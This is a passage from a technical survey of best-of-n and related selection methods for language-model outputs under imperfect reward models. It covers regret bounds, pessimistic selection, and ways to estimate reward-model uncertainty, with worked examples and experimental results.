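The experiments used far more data than that. In one, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt, and the researchers reversed the relationship between proxy score and true reward for the highest-scoring answers. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. In another, they trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on preferences from a larger model that served as the true reward, using 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. When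 the true reward rose and then fell, tuning any of the three methods avoided the decline. When a proxy was wrong from the start, it was best not to select at all.

Much of this benefit comes from stopping optimization at the right point, which a well-chosen n also does. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes the improvement over standard best-of-n as limited, probably because best-of-n already keeps the KL divergence small unless n grows exponentially. Gui and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between soft selection and limiting n.

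### Staying close in meaning

KL divergence is a poor measure of distance between individual texts. For a rule that always returns one answer, the divergence from the base model is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain many tokens, and two sentences that differ only in "I will" and "I'll" count as entirely different outputs. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, calculated this divergence for 128 answers to a question about Broadway actors and got values from 627 to 5,870. In most of their tests, subtracting a KL penalty from the proxy score did not improve on best-of-n.

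They instead reward candidates for being similar to the rest of the pool. Their rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

s_i + γ · (average similarity between candidate i and the pool),

where γ sets the strength of the restraint. They measure similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The most similar candidate is also the one closest to the whole pool in Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much it costs to turn one distribution into another when changes between similar texts are cheap. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) calls both the KL and the Wasserstein version regularized best-of-n.

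Jinnai and colleagues tested the similarity rule on general instructions and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The base models had 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the pools contained up to 128 candidates. A stronger reward model's scores served as the true reward, and the three proxy reward models had rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with them. The rule outperformed both best-of-n and selection by similarity alone in a wide range of settings.

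These tasks have many acceptable answers, and a typical answer is often a good one. On a hard mathematics problem, where most candidates are wrong, the same bonus would favor a common mistake over a rare correct solution. If two candidates count as similar only when their final answers match, the added term is the candidate's share of the vote, and the rule combines best-of-n with self-consistency.

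### How much best-of-n can lose

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how good any selection method can be when the reward model is imperfect. They measure success by regret, which is the average true reward of a target distribution minus that of the answers the method returns. The target can be any distribution of good answers, including one that no practical method could sample from.

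Their result depends on two quantities. One is the reward model's squared error, ε², the average of (proxy score − true reward)² over the base model's answers. The other is the coverage ratio,

C = average of (target probability / base probability), over answers drawn from the target.

C measures coverage in the theorists' sense, not the pass rate. Suppose 5% of the base model's answers are correct and the target is the base model restricted to its correct answers. Each correct answer is then 20 times as likely under the target as under the base model, so C = 20.

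Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼·√(C·ε²). For best-of-n with a sufficiently large pool and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove an upper bound of the following form, apart from a constant factor:

C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n·ε²).

The part that falls with n is the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as the target's answers, and the part that grows with n is the loss from the reward model's errors. The square root comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Let w be the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. The average error among selected answers is the average of w times the error over the base model's answers. By the inequality, this is at most √((average of w²) · ε²). In best-of-n, w is at most n and averages 1, so the average of w² is at most n.

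For example, if C = 20 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is about 0.30 at n = 100, falls to its minimum of 0.24 near n = 250, and rises to 1.0 at n = 10,000, where it no longer guarantees anything. The limit for an ideal method, √(C·ε²), is 0.045.

At the best n, the regret bound for best-of-n shrinks with ε^(2/3) rather than with ε, a factor of ten difference when ε is 0.001. Huang and colleagues show that a tighter analysis can't remove this weakness, because for every n there are problems with a small coverage ratio on which best-of-n has a regret of about ε^(2/3). There are also problems on which the regret grows with √(n·ε²).

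Best-of-n does better if no answer is much more likely under the target than under the base model. Let C∞ be the largest ratio of target probability to base probability for any answer. The part of the bound that falls with n shrinks exponentially, as e^(−n/C∞). With a well-chosen n, the regret is within a logarithmic factor of √(C∞·ε²). But C∞ can be far larger than C. If the target raises one answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and otherwise matches the base model, C is about 2 and C∞ is 1,000.

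In the example of the base model restricted to its correct answers, every correct answer has the same ratio, so C and C∞ are equal. Best-of-n with a well-tuned n is therefore nearly optimal on problems where answers are either right or wrong. Most experiments in this field use such problems.

### InferenceTimePessimism

To avoid the weakness of best-of-n on other problems, Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which they define as half of (average of w² − 1). The penalty therefore applies to the same quantity that multiplies the squared error in the argument above. The best distribution under this penalty gives each answer the weight

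w(y) = max(0, (s(y) − t)/β),

where the threshold t makes the average weight equal to 1. Answers that score below t have no chance of selection. Above t, the weight rises in proportion to the score, and a larger β spreads the selection over more answers.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample n candidates from the base model and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which their average weight is 1.
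3. Draw a new series of candidates and accept each with probability w/W, where W is the weight of the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted candidate. If the system accepts none of them, return one more sample from the base model.

With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 and β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. The weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. If 1.0 is the highest possible score, W is 3, and the acceptance probabilities are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1. If the four scores are equally common among new candidates, the algorithm selects them with probabilities of 0%, 0%, 25% and 75%. With β = 1, the threshold would drop to −0.45 and the selection probabilities would be 16%, 21%, 26% and 36%. With β = 0.1, the algorithm would select only candidates with the top score.

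The linear weight also needs fewer samples. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the weight is at most 21, so the algorithm usually accepts a candidate within a few dozen draws. The exponential factor in the tilted distribution can reach e^20, or about 485 million, so the same accept-or-reject procedure could need hundreds of millions of draws.

With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism achieves a regret of about √(C·ε²), which matches the theoretical limit apart from a constant. The guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, so extra samples never weaken it. Accuracy can still drop as n grows if it started above the guaranteed level. The right β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know, so they have to tune β.

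Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, MATH and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions, with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew subsets from them. They used the same candidates to find the threshold and to make the selection. The table gives the results on GSM8K for two base models, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%.

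| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +0.87% | −5.61% | +4.15% | −12.10% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +5.61% | +4.10% | +25.41% | +22.46% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.03% | +12.12% | +57.30% | +58.31% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +12.44% | +13.12% | +53.19% | +63.69% |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-n made answers worse than no selection, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented the loss. With ArmoRM, InferenceTimePessimism brought no benefit, and on Mistral-7B it lost part of best-of-n's improvement. A plot of every answer's score for one GSM8K question shows that ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, and a large n is an advantage when that happens.

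The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because the researchers fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n but reported the best β for their own algorithm. With OASST, a much smaller n would have avoided most of the damage. The researchers acknowledge that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well tuned, and they attribute this to the use of right-or-wrong tasks, where their theory predicts it. The experiments therefore show that InferenceTimePessimism protects against a badly chosen n, but not that it selects better answers than best-of-n with a well-tuned n.

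Restraint helps with some reward models and lowers accuracy with others, so *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it for each prompt. The method uses the pool's highest scores to estimate how heavy the tail of the score distribution is. It selects aggressively when the tail is light and cautiously when it is heavy. This fits the theory of error tails, but the method measures only the tail of the scores, which could also be heavy because a few answers really are exceptional.

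### The case for well-tuned best-of-n

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal. Adam Block also worked on the paper that reached that conclusion. The new analysis keeps the basic setting, in which a method can only sample answers and score them, but measures success, error and coverage differently.

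The measure of success becomes the win rate, which is the probability that the selected answer is better than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. For open-ended writing, people can say which of two answers they prefer, but nobody observes a numerical true reward. Sriraman and Block argue that averaging true rewards is therefore somewhat artificial.

The reward model's pairwise error, e, is how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random answers from the base model. This measure suits best-of-n better than squared error does, because doubling every score would change the squared error but not the selected answer.

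They replace the coverage ratio with L(M), the share of the target's probability that would be lost if no answer could be more than M times as likely as under the base model. For the target above with C = 20, L(M) is zero when M is at least 20 and one half when M is 10.

Under these premises, the regret of best-of-n in win rate is at most a constant times

n · e · log(1/e) + L(n / log(1/e)).

Sriraman and Block also prove that every method has, on some problems, a regret of at least about the smallest possible value of M·e + L(M). Best-of-n with the right n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method can do much better in general. If n is too large, however, the n·e term dominates and the answers can get worse.

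Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant to prevent that. It samples n candidates, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top n/M. With M = 16 and n = 1,600, it picks at random from the best 100. Selection is about as strong as in best-of-16 and does not get stronger as n increases. The regret bound is L(M) + M·e + 1/n, again apart from a constant, so more samples can only improve it. Developers still have to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when this protection isn't needed.

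For the four example scores, the rules give these probabilities of selection:

| Rule | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Soft best-of-n, β = 0.2 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 11.2% | 83.1% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Random choice from the top half (M = 2) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

If the reward model wrongly raised the top candidate's score from 1.0 to 3.0 and β stayed the same, soft best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism would choose that candidate almost every time. The random choice from the top half would not change, because it uses only the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared rule's regret, measured by win rate, can exceed their variant's by any factor, even with the best β.

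The two sets of theorems are compatible because they concern different measures, average reward and win rate. Huang and colleagues show best-of-n failing on problems where very rare answers have a high true reward. Suppose almost all answers have a true reward near 0.01 and one in a thousand has a reward of 1. A method that always returns the best of the ordinary answers gets about 0.99 less average reward than one that finds the rare answer. Its win rate is at most 0.1 percentage points lower, because it already beats nearly everything the base model produces. A small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in average reward.

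The disagreement disappears on right-or-wrong problems. If the base model's accuracy is p and the selected answers have accuracy a, the win rate is ½ + (a − p)/2, so the method with the higher accuracy always has the higher win rate, and both papers conclude that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. The choice of measure matters for tasks with many degrees of quality. A developer who wants a few exceptional results, such as unusually good research ideas, has more reason to use average reward than one who wants users to prefer the new answers most of the time.

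### A test in robot control

In the robot-control study mentioned earlier, published in November 2026, Khattar and colleagues tested restraint outside language tasks. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a physics simulator scored each for safety and progress. The researchers ran 60 cases ten times each and deliberately introduced one of three errors into the scoring simulator: random errors of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. The robot itself acted in an accurate simulation, so they could measure the actual effect of each choice.

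Selection still helped overall. Averaged over the three errors, the share of runs that completed the task without a safety violation rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. With an error-free verifier, it reached 49.8%. But safe completion clearly declined in some groups of tasks. In five human-safety tasks where the simulated arm responded too strongly, it fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18% of runs. When the test was repeated with more runs, safe completion fell similarly, from 77% to 64%. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, so they are examples of the problem and don't show how common it is.

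Soft best-of-n with 75 candidates improved results modestly. At the best setting for each error, which differed between errors, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with position errors. Violations fell in all three cases. Each figure comes from 600 runs and has a margin of error of about three points. Two of the results are higher than the 49.8% for the error-free verifier. Apart from chance, a likely reason is that the verifier looks only five control steps ahead, so even an accurate score is only a proxy for finishing the task safely.

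The researchers also changed the weights of the safety and progress scores, using a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026). They chose the weights that gave the highest accurate score on saved decisions, then compared soft selection with the old and new weights. In the five human-safety tasks, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across all test cases in which the arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the arm responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. For both of these errors, the weights came from only three cases, which may be too few to represent the rest. With position errors, the fitted safety weight was zero, and both safe completions and violations increased.

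A stricter rule that excludes every action with a predicted violation would not solve the problem either. When the researchers applied this rule to saved decisions with position errors, the number of unsafe actions it selected rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The verifier had predicted that all of these actions were safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have removed them.

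## What a reward model's uncertainty is and how it is measured

The selection rules described so far treat every score as equally reliable, whether the reward model's training data contained thousands of similar answers or none. An uncertainty estimate measures how far a score might be from the true value. Pessimistic selection uses this estimate to rank candidates by proxy score minus a penalty for uncertainty, which helps only if the penalty falls on the scores that are too high.

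### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a PRM gives a partial proof a score of 0.5, an estimate that the base model has a 50% chance of finishing it correctly. The latest step may be sound, and the training data may include many similar steps from which the base model succeeded half the time. In that case the uncertainty is aleatoric, because it comes from the outcome itself, and a better reward model would still give 0.5. Alternatively, the training data may contain nothing like this step, so the true chance could be 10% or 90%, and 0.5 is only a guess between them. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more training data of the right kind would reduce it.

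The law of total variance separates the two kinds. Let Y be 1 if the finished proof is correct and 0 if it is not, and let q be the chance of success. The training data do not determine q exactly, so q has a distribution over the values that fit them. Then

Var(Y) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q),

where E[q(1 − q)] is the aleatoric part and Var(q) is the epistemic part. If q is certainly 0.5, the parts are 0.25 and 0. If q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, they are 0.09 and 0.16. The total is 0.25 both times, so neither the score nor the total variance distinguishes the sound step from the unfamiliar one.

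Penalizing aleatoric uncertainty can make selection worse. Suppose one proof has a known 10% chance of success and another has a known 1% chance. The standard deviations of their outcomes are 0.30 and 0.10. If each proof's score is its probability of success, subtracting the standard deviation gives −0.20 for the first and −0.09 for the second, so the proof less likely to succeed ranks higher.

The amount of aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the score predicts. A finished solution to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so in principle all doubt about it is epistemic. A preference score predicts human judgment, and some of its uncertainty can be aleatoric because careful people can disagree about the same answer.

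PRMs have a further source of error, which Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate from the others. The language model whose continuations supply the training labels may be stronger than the base model that later works with the PRM. The error then splits into

score − q_base = (score − q_label) + (q_label − q_base),

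where q_label and q_base are the chances of success for the labeling model and the base model. In their tests, errors on familiar kinds of problems centered on zero, and errors on a geometry dataset left out of training were much larger. When a weak 2-billion-parameter model did the continuing, the scores were too high on average. Qiao and colleagues call the difference between the two models "policy uncertainty", but it acts as a systematic bias, and more labels from the same strong model would not reduce it.

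### Calibration, low scores and the base model's confidence

A PRM is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 70% of solutions with a score of 0.7 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

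Calibration describes a large set of predictions, while uncertainty concerns a single one. A process reward model (PRM) that gave every solution the base model's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not help choose between solutions.

A low score does not mean that a process reward model is uncertain. A score of 0.02 for a solution with an obvious arithmetic error may be one of the most reliable scores the model produces. Some methods use √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty of a score μ, but this depends only on the score, so a sound step and an unfamiliar step with the same score get the same uncertainty.

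The base model's confidence is the probability it gives to an answer, or the share of its samples that reach that answer. It can be high for a common mistake. It also doesn't directly depend on the reward model's training data, so even if 60 of 64 samples contain the same unusual argument, the reward model's score for that argument may be unreliable.

### Estimates from disagreement

Estimators differ in where they get their spread of scores and in what they cost.

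| Estimator | Source of the spread | Cost of scoring a candidate | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| J separate reward models | Random starting weights, sometimes different data | J full passes | Epistemic |
| J small heads on one model | Random starting weights of the heads | About one pass | Epistemic, in the heads only |
| Dropout | Random parts of the network switched off | J passes, or J runs of the last layer | Epistemic, roughly |
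| Bayesian last layer | Range of weights that fit the data | About one pass | Epistemic, in the last layer only |
| Prompted verifier | Different written critiques | Many generations | Both |
| Distribution as output | Variation in the training labels | One pass, or many runs of a small network | Depends on the design |

An ensemble consists of J reward models that developers train separately. If their scores for an answer are r_1 to r_J, with mean r̄, the uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation

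u = √( Σ (r_j − r̄)² / (J − 1) ).

Models with different starting weights are expected to agree where the data determine the score and differ elsewhere. A version that needs less compute runs one language model and attaches several small networks, called heads, to its embedding of the answer.

*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimators, explains why training low-compute ensembles of heads includes two penalties. The first keeps each head near its own random starting point, because heads that learn from the same data can become nearly identical. The second pulls the scores toward zero, because preference training doesn't fix their overall level. Without it, two heads could rank every pair of answers the same way while one gives scores three points higher, and the formula would then show a large disagreement that is irrelevant to selection.

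Dropout switches off a random part of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on during scoring. Repeated passes then give different scores, and the standard deviation of those scores is the uncertainty estimate. The method needs only one trained model and can also guide a tree search over partial solutions. But the passes share most of their weights, so they vary less than separately trained models do.

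Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution over the model's weights and update it with the training data. The exact result is out of reach for a large network, so the Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the best weights, often for the last layer alone. If z is the embedding of an answer, *RewardUQ* calculates its uncertainty as

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

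The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ is the strength of the prior. Suppose an embedding has two features, λ is 1, and the data consist of 100 comparisons in which the answers differ only in the first feature, by 1. An answer with embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.

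This version of H takes less computation to update because it omits the weights that the full approximation gives to each comparison. Without those weights, reversing every preference label would leave the uncertainty unchanged, so the estimate can detect unfamiliar features but not incorrect labels.

*RewardUQ* trained these estimators on three preference datasets, using language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of heads beat it on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it was already a reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) likewise reports that ensembles and dropout usually pick out more reliable scores than random selection does,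 but not consistently across its three datasets.

### Entropy of a prompted verifier

A prompted verifier has no reward head, but it can judge the same step several times. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct write ten critiques of each step at a temperature of 1.0. After each critique, they read off the probability p_i that the model gave to the verdict "this step contains an error". Their estimate, CoT Entropy, is the entropy of the average probability p̄:

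H(p̄) = −p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄).

The total uncertainty, H(p̄), is zero when the critiques all lead to the same certain verdict and highest when p̄ is one half. The average of the separate entropies H(p_i) measures the aleatoric part, and H(p̄) minus that average measures the epistemic part. If every critique leads to a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If half lead to 0.02 and half to 0.98, the total is also 1 bit, but 0.86 bits are epistemic.

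The test used 1,152 human-labeled steps from solutions to 150 MATH problems, and 11.2% of the steps contained errors. Ye and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen wrong verdict had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50% by chance. CoT Entropy scored 68.0%, and a measure based on how similar the critiques were in meaning scored 66.1%. Asking the model whether its verdict was true scored 32.9%, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The epistemic part of the uncertainty alone predicted errors almost as well as the total.

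A rate of 68% is a modest success, and the method takes a lot of computation. Each step needs ten critiques plus one more for the verdict, and the solutions averaged 7.7 steps. Scoring 16 candidates of that length would take over 1,300 generations from a model far larger than most base models in this field. The word "epistemic" also has a narrow meaning here, because all the critiques come from one model with fixed weights, and a misconception that affects all of them produces no entropy.

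### Process reward models with a Beta distribution

A reward model can also learn to output a distribution directly. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, did this with BetaPRM, a PRM for mathematics problems that combine text and images. Their training data record how many of 16 continuations from each partial solution reached the correct answer. An ordinary PRM uses the observed share as its target, as if it were exact. But if the true chance of success is 50%, the count can easily be anywhere from 5 to 11, so the target can range from 0.31 to 0.69.

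BetaPRM outputs a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ. Together they define a Beta distribution over the chance of success q, with variance μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1), which is the Var(q) term in the law of total variance. With μ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.29 for κ = 2 and 0.07 for κ = 50, so κ can distinguish the unfamiliar step in the partial proof from the sound one. Training maximizes the probability of the observed count, with an added penalty for a high κ when μ is far from the observed share. However, κ comes from a single network. For a step unlike anything in the training data, κ is an extrapolation, and nothing in training forces it to be low.

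Li and colleagues built BetaPRM on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and used each to select among 16 candidates from InternVL2.5-8B. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than with a standard PRM. The standard PRM ranked candidates by their average step score, while BetaPRM also subtracted a penalty for the share of highly uncertain steps, so the gain reflects both the new training and the penalty. In a separate experiment on when to stop sampling, with PRMs built on InternVL2.5-8B, using BetaPRM's learned uncertainty gave 0.7 to 3.6 points more accuracy than using the formula √(μ(1 − μ)) with a standard PRM. The two PRMs' scores also differed in that experiment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty either.

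### BayesianPRM

BayesianPRM (Qiao and colleagues, October 2026) combines an ensemble with a weighting that favors low scores. It attaches 20 heads to InternVL3-8B and adds a fixed random network to each one to keep the heads different. Another network, trained on held-out data, gives more weight to the heads that best predict the success counts for a given kind of partial solution. BayesianPRM then multiplies each head's weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is that head's score, and returns the weighted average of the scores.

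The last adjustment penalizes disagreement between heads. If two equally weighted heads score a step at 0.81 and 0.79, BayesianPRM returns 0.80. If they score it at 0.9 and 0.7, the average is still 0.80, but BayesianPRM returns 0.70. It outputs only this adjusted score, without a separate uncertainty.

Qiao and colleagues compared it with other PRMs built on InternVL3-8B, including DreamPRM, which adjusts the weight of each training dataset. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of problems with images, with 16 candidates from each of two base models.

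| Selection method | InternVL3-8B candidates | Qwen3-VL-8B candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 51.79% | 49.39% |
| Self-consistency | 54.32% | 52.19% |
| Standard PRM | 54.96% | 52.24% |
| DreamPRM | 55.58% | 52.30% |
| BetaPRM | 55.65% | 52.35% |
| BayesianPRM | 56.50% | 53.05% |

The gain over a standard PRM is 1.54 points on the InternVL3-8B candidates and 0.81 with the other base model. A plain average of the heads reached 55.35% on the InternVL3-8B candidates, so most of the 1.54 points came from the weighting. These gains are small. Retraining with another random seed typically changed the InternVL3-8B results on a single benchmark by half a point to more than a point.

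In the same experiments, better calibration did not always lead to better selection. On solutions from InternVL3-8B, BayesianPRM had the lowest expected calibration error, 0.186 against 0.257 for the standard PRM. BetaPRM had a higher error than the standard PRM, at 0.286, but selected slightly better answers. Qiao and colleagues left the quantile method of Park and colleagues out of this comparison because it needs an extra calibration set. In a separate test with such a set, BayesianPRM selected correct answers 0.74 points more often than the quantile method.

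### Diffusion Reward Models

BetaPRM can represent only the shapes that a Beta distribution allows, and human ratings often have several peaks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined answers that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and found that ratings of the same answer differed by at least two points in 43% of cases. An average score does not distinguish an answer that everyone found mediocre from one that half the raters loved and half did not.

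The reward model DRM keeps an 8-billion-parameter language model fixed and adds a small diffusion network. This network turns random noise into a reward step by step, guided by the embedding of the question and answer. Each run gives a different reward, and 32 runs approximate a distribution. One version was trained on 569,000 examples with ratings for up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and another on 273,000 preference pairs.

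The version of DRM trained on ratings averaged 66.2 on six measures from five reward-model benchmarks. ArmoRM, which outputs a single score, averaged 62.3, and QRM, which predicts a fixed set of quantiles, averaged 64.1. Wang and colleagues describe both as matched in data and underlying model. URM, which predicts a normal distribution, scored 66.1, nearly the same as DRM. The reward model from which DRM takes its fixed language model scored 64.3 with its original output layer, and two thirds of DRM's lead over it comes from one benchmark, RMB. DRM's more general distribution therefore brings little advantage in average accuracy over a normal one.

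The spread of DRM's scores follows human disagreement. Its helpfulness scores formed separate peaks for 63% of answers that received both low and high ratings, compared with 38% of answers on which raters differed by at most one point. This is aleatoric uncertainty, because the network learns to reproduce the variation in the ratings. Running DRM more times reduces the random noise in its average score but does not show whether the training data covered the answer.

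### The test an estimator must pass

For pessimistic selection, an uncertainty estimate has to be large for answers whose scores are too high, even when compared only with other top-scoring answers to the same question. Many common tests are easier, because an estimator can do well on them by separating hard questions from easy ones, even if it doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

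In DRM, the reward distribution was much more useful for recognizing doubtful choices than for making better ones. Wang and colleagues estimated the chance that the runner-up in a pool deserved a higher reward than the winner, and set aside the 30% of questions where that chance was highest. Accuracy was 57.0% on the remaining MATH questions, compared with 50.8% on all of them. When the system had to answer every question, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each candidate's average reward raised best-of-32 accuracy, averaged over five tasks, only from 57.64% to 57.80%.

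*RewardUQ* comes closer to the right test by counting confident mistakes. It gives each answer an interval around its score, and a mistake is confident when the worse answer's interval lies entirely above the better answer's. This detects estimators that pass a calibration test by reporting very wide intervals, because such intervals always overlap and never allow a confident choice. But the test uses ordinary pairs of answers, not the highest-scoring ones.

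In the earlier example, 5% of candidates are correct, one wrong answer in 50 outscores every correct one, and best-of-64 is right 28% of the time. If an uncertainty estimate removes 90% of these overrated answers and nothing else, accuracy rises to 85%. If it instead finds every scoring error except those in the overrated answers, accuracy stays at 28%, although the estimate would score very well on a test that averages over all candidates. Even with the first estimate, accuracy falls to 14% with 1,024 candidates, because a sample that large usually contains at least one of the remaining overrated answers.

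There is little evidence that these estimates pass this test. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving that the estimated epistemic uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their errors.

### When reward models share a mistake

Disagreement is a poor guide when reward models make the same mistake. For example, five reward models might be trained on the same solutions, in which correct ones often end with a check of the result and wrong ones seldom do. A new solution contains an error and ends with a check that repeats it. The five models score it at 0.92, 0.93, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. A correct solution that uses an unusual method and has no check gets 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The wrong solution has both a higher average (0.93 against 0.79) and a lower standard deviation (0.01 against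 0.14), so a penalty for disagreement would increase its lead.

Afrin and Shihab describe the problem with a simple model. Reward model j makes an error c + u_j, where c is common to all J models and the u_j are independent of c and of each other, with equal variance. The average score has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the mean score, is

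(J − 1)/J · Var(u).

The common error c does not affect the disagreement. If five models have Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, their average score has an error variance of 1.02 and their disagreement is 0.08. If instead Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, the error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. Disagreement is ten times lower in the first case, even though the error variance of the average score is about five times higher.

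Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting an error common to all the reward models requires outside information, such as correctness labels, or extra assumptions about the errors. The core of the proof is that, for any set of scores, adding some amount to a candidate's assumed true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's assumed error leaves the scores unchanged. The scores therefore cannot show which assumption is right.

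Shared errors also limit the value of a larger ensemble. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then J models reduce error variance only as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 20 models are equivalent to 1.9 independent models, and even a much larger ensemble would not be equivalent to more than two. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four models, so the true figure may be higher.

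Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members had different random seeds in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than when only the later reward-model training differed. Even in the more varied ensembles, all members shared some errors, which selection could still exploit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks as one over the square root of the ensemble's size if the members' errors are unbiased. It also notes that members built from the same language model may not meet that condition. Measures of unfamiliarity, such as how badly a small network predicts an answer's features, don't rely on disagreement between members, but they too can miss mistakes that are familiar from the training data.

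Correctness labels can reveal common errors, but measuring them precisely takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived an upper limit on how much scoring errors can worsen selection, which developers can calculate from labeled pairs of answers to the same question. With 80 pairs from GSM8K, the limit was too high to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

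## Penalizing uncertain scores when choosing a finished answer

Pessimistic selection ranks each candidate by

s − λu,

where s is the proxy score, u is the estimated uncertainty of that score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system returns the candidate with the highest result. With λ = 0, the rule is ordinary best-of-n.

Suppose candidate A has a score of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5, and candidate B has a score of 1.6 and an uncertainty of 0.3.

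| λ | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 1.54 | A |
| 1/3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.45 | B |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.30 | B |

A leads by 0.4 points but has 1.2 more uncertainty, so the choice changes from A to B once λ passes 0.4/1.2, or 1/3. Adding the same amount to both uncertainties would not affect the choice, so the penalty matters only if u differs between candidates for the same question. Some methods penalize the variance, u², instead. The choice then changes at λ = 0.19, so a value of λ that suits one method may be wrong for another.

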